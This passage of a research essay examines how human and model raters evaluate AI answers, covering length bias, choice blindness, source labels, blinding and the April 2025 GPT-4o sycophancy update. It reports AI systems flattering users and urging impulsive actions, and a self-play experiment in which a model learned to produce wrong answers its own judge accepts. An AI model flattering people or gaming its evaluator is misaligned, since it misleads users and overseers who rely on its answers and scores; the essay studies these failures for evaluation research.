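The study is therefore good evidence that satisfaction and honesty can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence that people in particular fell for the misleading answers. It does suggest that those answers harmed the shoppers. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language harmed the purchases people later made, and the harm linked to paltering nearly doubled after training. A satisfaction score given before the product arrives can't reflect that harm. Raters in most blind studies are in a similar position,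 because they never have to act on the advice they approve.

### Verdicts that raters don't recognise

Researchers often ask raters to explain their choices, partly to check that they were paying attention. An experiment on "choice blindness" casts doubt on those explanations. Psychologists first demonstrated the effect by asking people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapping the photographs, and asking for reasons. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

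Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with AI answers. In each trial, the fifty participants picked the better of two answers, then explained their choice on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, four per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

Some participants justified the wrong answer in detail. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, but then praised the other answer as specific and accurate when shown it, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

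The 91% is less precise than the published interval of 86% to 94% suggests, because all 18 detections came from 11 people. Some participants may have noticed a swap and not bothered to object. Nine people who detected none of their swaps at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one answer, so participants had to rely on memory.

The experiment suggests that raters' written reasons shouldn't be treated as proof that they chose on substance. Their reasons for swapped answers were about as long as their reasons for answers they had actually chosen, and took about as long to write. The experiment doesn't show that people prefer padding, or that the original choices were wrong, since someone can make a sensible choice and soon forget the details.

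Replacing people with models doesn't reliably solve the problem, because model judges can also accept a false account of their own choices. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in view. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when the record showed its choice without its reasoning.

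### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its users' preferences and its own testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. In such trials, OpenAI tracks measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users and completed the release on 25 April.

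The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By that Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, began restoring the previous version the next day, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up reward probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also thinks several changes combined to weaken the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. User feedback may therefore not have been the only cause, but the episode shows that a model can do well in a user trial for reasons its developer later regrets.

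It wasn't clear before the release that the testers were right. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their hands-on checks, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Still, the company decided that such concerns could block a future release even when user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

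### Time, expertise, tools and narrower questions

Defenders of human studies can reply that many of these raters worked under poor conditions. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, but Wen and colleagues allowed only three minutes. The correct answers in their reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can get such questions right given enough time. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether a longer limit would have kept their raters from being misled. More time also helps less when the problem is the raters' taste. The experts in OpenAI's GDPval study took more than an hour per comparison and still rewarded good formatting.

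Expertise helps more clearly, at least with factual mistakes. Wu and Aji's ratings imply that the experts would choose a correct 100-word answer over one with several major errors about 83% of the time, compared with 59% for the crowd. The experts also favoured long answers less than the other judges did. The size of the advantage is uncertain because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons. The experts were well educated but did not specialise in the subjects of the questions, so specialists might do better. These results don't settle whether experts' taste should outweigh users' on matters of opinion.

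The raters in the programming task knew Python and could run every program, but their approval of faulty programs still rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Their tests were too similar to the simple ones the model had learned to pass. A checking tool is more useful when it covers cases the system couldn't prepare for. Chandna and colleagues included such a tool in their corrected reading task, a marker showing whether each quotation appeared in the passage. But they changed several other things at the same time and used a reward model as the judge, so their result can't show how much the marker would help people.

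Asking narrower questions has had mixed results. Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer well above the long one with several minor errors (1158 against 993), reversing its overall verdict, but the crowd still rated the long, flawed answer higher (1036 against 963).

Hosking and colleagues found a similar weakness. They showed crowd workers some answers that belonged to a different request, and the workers marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction as well as irrelevance. Being off-topic doesn't make an answer false, so a poor general impression had apparently influenced the specific marks. The researchers suggest using trained, well-motivated raters, or several raters per answer with careful pooling of their verdicts, but they didn't test either remedy.

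On tasks with answer keys, researchers can avoid the problem by not relying on people's preferences. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue that crowd workers facing difficult questions may choose whichever answer looks more plausible or is longer. They therefore built a test for model judges from 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong. They don't measure how often people make such mistakes, and their method can't be used for the loan question, where neither reply is wrong.

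When raters compare advice, the natural way to narrow the question is to ask which reply is more helpful, but this may strengthen their preference for length. By Wu and Aji's overall ratings, the experts would choose the 100-word correct answer over the 50-word one about 68% of the time. For helpfulness alone, the figure rose to about 79%. The definition of helpfulness they were given included depth, and many users may well have wanted the longer answer.

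## Is preferring the longer answer a mistake?

If people are right to prefer longer answers, a rater who picks the 300-word reply to the loan question hasn't been fooled, and correcting win rates for length removes real differences in quality. If the preference is a mistake, length inflates raw win rates, including those from blind human studies.

Defenders of longer answers say that extra information often helps. A user who asks how to refuse a friend money, and has never done it before, may not think to ask what to do if the friend gets angry. A longer answer can cover that too. Critics reply that users spend time and attention on every sentence and a model judge doesn't, so the judge will overvalue detail.

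At 240 words a minute, the 80-word reply takes about 20 seconds to read and the 300-word reply about 75. The extra words are worth having if their benefit to the user outweighs the extra 55 seconds. A judge that ignores reading time will favour them if they help at all, so it will favour slightly useful material, such as the passage on household budgeting, that the user would rather skip. For a single decision about £500, one good extra idea would justify the 55 seconds. But someone who asks 20 questions a day and gets 220 unneeded words each time loses about 18 minutes a day.

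### What a regression on length can't see

Suppose the judge picks the longer reply in 60 of 100 comparisons like this one. In one version, the extra 220 words discuss attitudes to debt in different cultures. In another, they suggest what to say if the friend keeps asking and warn against promising money later. A regression on length gets the same data in both cases, so it subtracts the same amount, though only the first case warrants the correction.

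In the second case, the system's answer was longer because it contained more useful advice. Statisticians call length a post-treatment variable here because it is partly a result of which system wrote the answer. Holding length constant removes part of the difference the comparison was supposed to measure.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes this problem in a study of how training a model's style changed the disclosures in its answers. Adjusting for the length of the finished answers "over-adjusted", so the researchers instead told each version of the model to aim for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. These assigned lengths reproduced most of the difference in disclosures. The researchers note that length was therefore enough to produce such a difference, but that this doesn't show the training produced it by changing length.

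Pairs of similar length can also be a poor guide to the answers users normally get. If one system usually writes 80 words and the other 300, their answers match in length only when the first writes an unusually long answer or the second an unusually short one.

### Length in early preference training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) faced this choice before chatbots were in wide use. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained OpenAI models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They treated choosing the right length as part of the task, because whether a shorter or longer summary is better can depend on how much coverage the reader will give up for brevity.

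The trained models had learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced people's preference for these summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only to imitate human summaries. Length had these effects even though the summaries were supposed to stay under 48 tokens, which left little room for padding.

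*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) instead changed the question put to raters. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, raters had to imagine that each writer had been given exactly that many tokens, and say who had used them better. Length then had no significant effect. This is an attractive alternative to regression because raters can credit useful content and penalise waste. But it measures how well each writer used the space, which doesn't show how long an answer the reader wanted. Both loan replies could use their space well, and the user might still want only the short one.

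The evidence that length was driving much of the apparent progress from preference training became much stronger with *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They trained small Llama models on three preference datasets and compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. On two of the datasets, a shift towards longer answers explained 70% to 90% of the improvement in reward.

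The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. This worked about as well as ordinary preference training. On a question-answering dataset, the model trained with the formula beat the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on preferences. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%.

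Training on length alone apparently did more than teach the models to pad their answers. It may also have made the answers more descriptive. Singhal and colleagues had the untrained model write eight answers to each request and kept the longest. These were longer than the answers from the model trained on length alone, but they won only 48% and 52% of the time on the two datasets. The judges in these tests were language models too, and may have had a length bias of their own.

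On the third dataset, technical questions from Stack Exchange, the team balanced the training data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred than shorter ones. The new model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the model with ordinary training, and won 57% of comparisons between the two. So at least on technical questions, much of the extra length was unnecessary even by a model judge's standards.

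### People and models on the same pairs

One direct way to test whether people like length itself is to lengthen an answer without improving it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o lengthen an answer to each but "change nothing else". GPT-4o then shortened the result, so that both answers in the final pair were rewrites. The team made similar pairs for jargon and for structure, such as lists. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each one.

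| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |

People preferred the shorter answer about two-thirds of the time. But in Hu and colleagues' study, raters chose the longer answers 62% of the time when a prompt asking for detail had produced them. The raters and questions differed, but the most likely explanation is that the extra words in Hu's study more often added useful information. People don't seem to like length for its own sake, and a single correction for length would be too harsh in one study and too lenient in the other.

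The rate at which human raters preferred the longer answer is based on 89 pairs with a majority winner, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 44%. The preference for shorter answers is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it wasn't strong. The published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about 14 of those pairs.

The rewriting may also have changed the content. In the paper's example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes one that recommends jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. The longer sentence has more information but is much harder to read, so people may have been rejecting stilted prose more than length.

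The two human raters in *Judging the Judges* liked formatted text much less than most model judges did. But Bharadwaj and colleagues used many more raters and found that people liked structure, such as bullet points, about as much as the reward models did. A leaderboard that subtracts the effect of lists may be removing something that readers want.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to reduce the reward models' preference for length by training them on examples in which the padded answer lost. Afterward, the models chose the longer answer about 45% of the time, down 15 percentage points. But their rate of disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Mukherjee and Sitaram had found much the same when they removed length from judges' activations.

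Not every reward model wrongly favours longer answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four recent reward models were more accurate on school maths when the correct answer was the concise one.

Experts may rely on length more than the crowd did in these tests. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality. When 51 practising lawyers compared the documents in pairs, they chose the better one 66.9% of the time. The better documents were usually longer, so the team rewrote the worse document in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and asked lawyers to judge again.

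The analysis assumes that length helps the longer document as much as it hurts the shorter one. If Q is the lawyers' preference for the better document apart from length, and L is the effect of length, they choose the better document at a rate of 50% + Q + L when it is longer and 50% + Q − L when it is shorter. L is therefore half the difference between the two rates. On this assumption, length accounted for about 66% of the better document's original lead over 50%. For the overall figure of 66.9%, that is about 11 of the 17 points. The assumption also implies that the lawyers would have chosen the better document only about 45% of the time when it was shorter.

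Yang and colleagues rightly warn against treating all of the lawyers' preference for longer documents as bias, because good legal work often has to cover unusual cases and other details that take up space. Rewriting the worse document to make it longer may also have improved it. However, the lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents, but 4.7 minutes to score one against a list of criteria. The team suggests that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. If so, the lawyers didn't always read both documents fully.

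### What users choose and what helps them

Users who ask their own questions have more reason to care whether an answer is useful. Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard comes closer to this situation than most tests because its comparisons appear during users' own conversations, which then continue from the answer they prefer. These users still usually preferred an answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than the other. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the wordiest models, from 5th to 10th place.

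Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, or six minutes of reading. Many users either wanted that much more material or voted without reading it all, and the votes don't show which. Scale AI acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the link between style and preference.

The guess that users associate a longer wait with more careful thought now looks weaker. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, the French government's public arena, where congestion sometimes slowed answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Slower answers had no detectable advantage in the vote, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points when the wait doubles. But when the first exchange took twice as long, visitors were 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question.

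Pairwise votes didn't reveal that drawback because a vote only compares two answers, so a delay that affects both can't change the result. Likewise, if both replies to the loan question have 300 words and the user wanted 80, one of them still wins. All answers may get longer without changing win rates. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the average output of non-reasoning models on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year.

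For some requests, it is fairly easy to say how long an answer should be. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) uses 304 prompts for which a short answer is clearly enough, such as requests for the capital of Australia or a one-line command. Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each and counted the characters a model used beyond it. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by a factor of ten or more. This excess is a much better definition of padding than "longer than the other answer", because it depends on the request. But they left out or rewrote prompts when reviewers couldn't agree on a minimal answer, and the loan question would probably have been among them.

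On harder questions, medium-length answers may be best. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people whether AI answers to reasoning problems were correct. When an answer was wrong, the estimated chance that a participant would notice was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones, which were still no more than 150 words. The pattern is plausible, since a short answer gives the reader little to check and a long one gives them too much. But it is based on only seven wrong answers, so each length group contained very few, and the medium ones may simply have had more obvious mistakes.

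Evidence from teaching favours shorter answers more clearly. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding afterwards, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. The researchers did not vary the length themselves, and a tutor may write more when a student is already struggling. However, in an experiment cited in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), longer dialogue and more information increased the mental effort people needed, which made them more inclined to stop using the system.

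Preference and usefulness can diverge in medical answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places in model judges' rankings on one set of medical questions. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning clinical answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, yet answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. These findings are also correlations, but they make it hard to argue that patients need the longer answer's extra detail to stay safe.

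### What would decide it

To separate length from content, researchers could write the loan advice with four useful points and with seven, each in a 150-word and a 300-word version. Comparing the same points at two lengths would show how people react to wordiness, and comparing four points with seven at the same length would show how much they value the extra advice. The researchers would need to check that the longer versions added no new facts, as happened in the exercise example.

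Raters should also have to spend the time a long answer takes. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) came close to this in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, where some people read pairs of answers and others listened to them. Listeners couldn't skip ahead on the first hearing and took an average of 136 seconds per comparison, against 79 for readers. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the same increase in length added 3.5 points out of 100 for listeners and 4.9 for readers. This suggests that people value length less when they can't skim, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Listening also differs from reading in other ways, and these raters didn't need the answers for anything.

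The best test would therefore use people who have a real request and aren't paid to read the reply. Each would get one version at random, since comparing versions would mean reading advice they hadn't asked for. A week later, the researchers could ask whether they had refused the loan, which parts of the advice they had used, and whether the friendship was intact. A separate group would compare the same versions side by side. If the longer version of the same four points won those comparisons but didn't help people more, the voters would have been rewarding padding. If people who got seven points handled the conversation better, it would be a mistake to apply a correction that cancelled the longer answer's lead.

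## Do blinded raters stay blind?

Any test of whether people prefer longer answers, or one system's answers to another's, assumes that raters judge the text and not its source. Removing the names is easy, but raters may still recognise a system by its style, and some know more about the study than they should.

### What a label does to a verdict

Researchers can measure how much the stated source affects a judge by attaching invented source labels to two answers and then swapping the labels. A judge that responds only to the text will give the same verdict both times.

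In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether source labels affect AI judges' verdicts. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. A line in the judge's prompt attributed each text to a human, a human expert, a large language model (LLM) or an unknown source. With GPT-4o as the judge, the first of two factual answers won 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second was labeled "unknown". With the labels swapped, it won 44% of the time, a shift of 18 points. On the stories, swapping "human" and "LLM" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 22.

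Swapping the labels moves the better label from one text to the other, so the shift includes the labels' effect twice. If the "human" label helps a story as much as the "LLM" label hurts it, a story labeled "human" would win about 8 to 11 percentage points more often against one labeled "LLM" than it would without labels.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found shifts towards the "human" label of 6 to 21 points on factual answers and 7 to 45 points on stories. Labels for the author's gender moved verdicts by up to 6 points in either direction with no clear pattern, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. A 6-point shift towards "human" from a single judge therefore means little, but all six judges favoured that label on both kinds of text, and most of the shifts on stories were well above the noise. The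 judges mentioned the source in at most 2% of their explanations, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias.

People react to such labels too, though less strongly. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct author labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

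| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The difference between the last two columns is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, but correct labels eliminated that lead. A study that revealed the sources would therefore have reached a different conclusion from a blind one.

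People were harder to sway when they could check a rule. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose this version 29% of the time when it was labelled as GPT-4's and 64% when it was labelled as Queneau's. People chose it 39% of the time under GPT-4's name and 18% under Queneau's, although only about 30 people saw each labelling. Advice on refusing a loan has no such rule, so labels may have more influence there.

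The 13.7 points may partly reflect Queneau's fame, because the label named him. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with plain labels such as "Human-authored", but they tested those labels only on models. These experiments also compared human with machine authorship, whereas most leaderboards compare AI systems with each other, so the experiments can't show how much a rater's opinion of OpenAI or Google would affect a verdict.

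### How raters recognise a system

In OpenAI's GDPval study, professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style or content, and they acknowledge that the professionals may still have recognised some systems. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

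Some clues to an output's source were also defects. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares until the team changed its prompt. An expert who had seen a few of these PDFs could have recognized the next one immediately. Removing the squares before grading would have hidden the source better, but it would also have hidden a defect that a client would notice.

GDPval compared models with professionals, so an expert could break the blind just by recognising that a machine had done the work. If the experts always recognised this, and reacted as Haverals and Martin's readers reacted to correct labels, the models' win rates would have been about 7 or 8 points too low. That assumption is pessimistic, and professionals judging a spreadsheet may care less about its author than readers of literary exercises do.

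People are not always good at recognising machine-written text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers stories, news articles and recipes and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The workers were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was the newer GPT-3. The most effective of three short training exercises raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55%. Workers often gave the same reason for opposite answers. For example, they cited spelling mistakes as a sign of both human and machine writing.

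This result was reassuring for blind studies in 2021, but it is weak evidence about raters today. Many of those workers underestimated what a language model could write, and people who use a chatbot every day may have learned its style. Each worker also read only five texts, while a rater in a long study may read dozens from the same two systems.

Language models may be better than people at identifying who wrote a text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, the titles and abstracts of scientific papers, each with five possible authors from the same field. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, did so 11% of the time.

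The gap between the model's 42% and the researchers' 11% overstates the model's skill, because guessing at random among five names would be right 20% of the time. The researchers did worse than chance, so something about the choices probably misled them. The model was about twice as accurate as guessing, which still threatens anonymous peer review.

But the result doesn't generalize well to AI systems. The model seems to have relied mainly on each researcher's usual topics, since its accuracy rose to 69% when the four wrong names came from unrelated fields. Two systems' answers to the loan question share a topic, so a rater would have to rely on style, which the study did not set out to test.

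Having only two AI systems to compare makes it easier for a rater to recognise which answers come from the same one, even without being able to name it. The rater only needs to notice that an answer with em dashes resembles one from earlier in the session. A rater who liked the earlier answer may then favour the new one before reading it properly.

### Rewriting every answer in one style

One remedy is to remove differences in style. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals by 49 experts with proposals by an AI system. The experts and the AI used the same template, with fields for the problem, method, experiments and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and 79 experts reviewed the results without knowing the source. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones.

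Twenty-four of the reviewers had a financial reason to care about the source, because they had also written proposals and the writers of the five best-rated human ideas each earned a $1,000 bonus. No one reviewed their own idea, but a reviewer who recognised a rival's could have gained by marking it down.

In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as chance. But the test was too small to establish that nobody could tell them apart. If it had included 50 judgments, for example, the margin of error would have been about 14 points either way.

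Rewriting can also change what the raters are judging. The study's first author checked every rewritten human proposal to make sure the rewriting had preserved its content. This was sensible, but it relied on the judgment of someone who knew the source of each proposal. The first author also picked the AI ideas for one of the study's three conditions, so that condition tested the AI together with a human selector.

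The method suits research proposals because a good idea can still be good when reworded. It works much less well for the loan question. "I can't lend you money, but I'd like to help you look at other options" and "Decline and propose alternatives" give the same advice, but only the first is something the user could say to a friend. Rewriting both in the same tone would erase that difference. It might also help one system more than the other, because clumsy prose has more room to improve.

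Patwardhan and colleagues left the style alone so that experts would judge the work as the model delivered it. A compromise is to remove only what has no value to the user, such as a system's name for itself, and to replace harmless habits such as em dashes in every answer. This preserves more of the answer but gives raters more clues about which model wrote it.

Researchers can check how a full rewrite affects raters' judgments by showing a separate group of raters the original and rewritten versions of the same answer. If raters prefer the original for one system and the rewrite for the other, the rewriting has changed how the two systems compare.

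### Asking raters to guess

Another approach leaves the answers as they are and measures how well the blinding worked. After giving their verdicts, raters guess which system wrote what, or say that they don't know. Medical researchers often summarise such guesses with Bang's blinding index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare with two alternatives. For each treatment or source, the formula is

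index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know"

An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, −1 means everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 means right and wrong guesses balanced out. By a common rule of thumb, blinding is good enough if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, although some researchers allow 0.3.

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), for example, cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart scans and guessed whether each had come from an AI system or a sonographer, a technician who performs ultrasound scans.

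| Source of the reading | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | 1,755 |

The index is (557 − 427) / 1,740, or 0.07, for the AI readings and (573 − 418) / 1,755, or 0.09, for the sonographers' readings. Both values are well within the usual limit but reliably above zero, so the cardiologists picked up faint clues.

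The many "don't know" responses make the blinding look better than it was. Of the cardiologists' guesses, 57% were correct. If those who said "don't know" had guessed equally well, both indices would have been around 0.14. As *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains, "don't know" may be a cautious reply from someone who has a suspicion.

A trial of laser therapy for nerve pain, *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* (2026), avoided this problem by making participants choose between "active" and "sham" and give a reason. Some participants who are only guessing will then appear to know, but with enough participants the right and wrong guesses should cancel out.

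Researchers need the index for both groups because one group's index can mislead on its own. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss, nearly all the patients assumed they were getting real acupuncture. All 42 who did receive it guessed correctly, for an index of 1, and 19 of the 21 who received the sham treatment also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. The first index alone would have suggested that blinding had failed completely.

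Blinding can work well when the outputs have little personal style. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025), senior radiologists tried to tell whether diagnostic material came from AI or a junior colleague. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest, and both indices were close to zero. A 300-word letter of advice contains many more clues to its source than a scan reading does.

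In pairwise judging, if a rater knows that each system wrote one of the two answers, a correct guess about one is also correct about the other. The two indices are therefore always equal, so they can't reveal a habit like that of the acupuncture patients.

A more serious complication is that a rater who can't tell which system is which may assume that the better answer came from the newer one. Suppose raters prefer the new system in 68% of pairs and always guess that their preferred answer is the new system's. They will be right 68% of the time, and the index will be 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The blinding has then failed by either rule of thumb, even though no rater recognised either system.

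The reason for a guess therefore matters. "It used em dashes" suggests that the rater recognized the system, whereas "it was better" suggests a guess based on the verdict. Researchers could also look separately at pairs the rater called a tie. If raters still identify the new system in most of those, a preference for the better answer can't easily explain it. Asking for the guess before the verdict would make clear which came first, but it would also make every rater think about the source.

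### Raters who aren't independent

Blinding is hardest when the rater helped build one of the systems. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise human judgments on 30 prompts to test a new method for training image generators. One of the paper's authors made all the judgments and generally preferred the new method's images for visual quality. The results for text accuracy were closer.

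This author would probably have recognised many of the images even with every label removed. The paper says that a rival method, FlowDPO, noticeably degrades image quality, and a researcher who has studied that fault will recognise it on sight. With only one judgment per comparison, nobody can check whether other raters would agree. With only 30 prompts, the margin of error would be up to about 18 percentage points even if the rater were impartial.

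Han and colleagues disclose who did the rating, and they used the first 30 test prompts instead of choosing favourable ones. The new method's images also scored higher than FlowDPO's on automatic measures not used in training. The conclusion may well be right, but the human test adds little to the evidence for it. Two or three outside raters would have added more, and rating 30 prompts would have taken them very little time compared with the hundreds of hours of computing used to train each model.

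Outside raters are instead tempted to ask a chatbot. Gloire and Mitra point out that a reviewer can now ask a model who wrote an anonymous paper and get an answer within seconds, but they didn't measure how often reviewers do this. A rater working from home could just as easily paste in both replies to the loan question and ask which is better.

If raters take their verdicts from a chatbot, the gap between the model judge and the "human" raters could shrink without the judge agreeing any more closely with unaided raters. Suppose the judge gives a system a win rate 16 points higher than unaided raters do. If a quarter of the raters' verdicts come from a chatbot whose verdicts match the judge's, the measured gap falls to 12 points. If half do, it falls to 8. Supervised sessions would prevent most of this, but they cost more and limit who can take part. Forbidding chatbots in the instructions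 costs little but is hard to enforce.

Raters can also work out what a study is about. If one answer in every pair is three times as long as the other, most people will notice within a few pairs, even if the researchers randomise which answer appears on the left. Some may then rate the longer answer higher because they think the study is testing thoroughness, and others may rate it lower because they suspect padding. If raters also realise that all the long answers come from one system, their opinion of the first few can affect how they judge the rest.

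Haverals and Martin reduced this risk by giving each participant only five comparisons and by never mentioning AI to those who saw no labels. Studies of length could do the same and mix in decoy pairs, in which the answers are equally long or the system that usually writes less has written the longer answer. Adding 200 decoys to a study of 400 pairs raises the cost of rating by half.

At the end of the study, researchers can ask raters what they think it was testing. If many mention length, the researchers can compare those raters' verdicts with the other raters' verdicts, as long as the analysis plan allows for it.

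## Do the checks survive when systems are optimised to win?

Researchers usually test a judge by collecting ordinary answers from several systems, asking people which are better, and counting how often the judge agrees. Agreement may be high on those answers but lower for a system that developers have trained, prompted or selected to score well with the judge. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answers keeps both kinds.

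Suppose that a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve. Across ordinary answers from many systems, quality has a standard deviation of 4 points and the error has one of 3. The scores then have a correlation of 0.8 with quality, which would satisfy most people who check judges. If a developer picks the highest-scoring answer from a set, the expected share of its lead over the average that comes from real quality is

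real share = q² / (q² + e²)

where q is the standard deviation of quality within the set and e is that of the error. For a set of ordinary answers, this is 16/25, or 64%. But twenty replies to the loan question from one system will be much more alike. If their quality has a standard deviation of only 1.5, the share falls to 2.25/11.25, or 20%. The judge is exactly as accurate as before, yet four-fifths of the winner's lead is error.

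Picking from a fixed set of answers only exploits errors the judge already makes on those answers. Repeated training can do more damage, because the system can learn to produce the kind of answer that the judge overrates.

### Self-play on school maths

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured that damage on GSM8K, where every problem has a known answer. Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then judged them itself without seeing the answer key. Training, which didn't use the key either, pushed the model towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. After two rounds of this "self-play", Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems and had a program compare its final answers with the key.

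Zhou also made the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, to keep its accuracy low and give the judge plenty of wrong answers to accept.

The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from about two-thirds to about nine in ten. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and left the rest of the training unchanged, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the original reward was at fault.

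The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before. They were tidy but contained arithmetic mistakes. A correction for length, such as the one in Arena's style control, would have had no padding to correct for.

The effect doesn't always take that form, or happen at all. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, as both writer and judge. In three of five runs, the answers got longer and the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no real change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise.

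### How large the gap can get

If a is the model's accuracy, the judge's pass rate is

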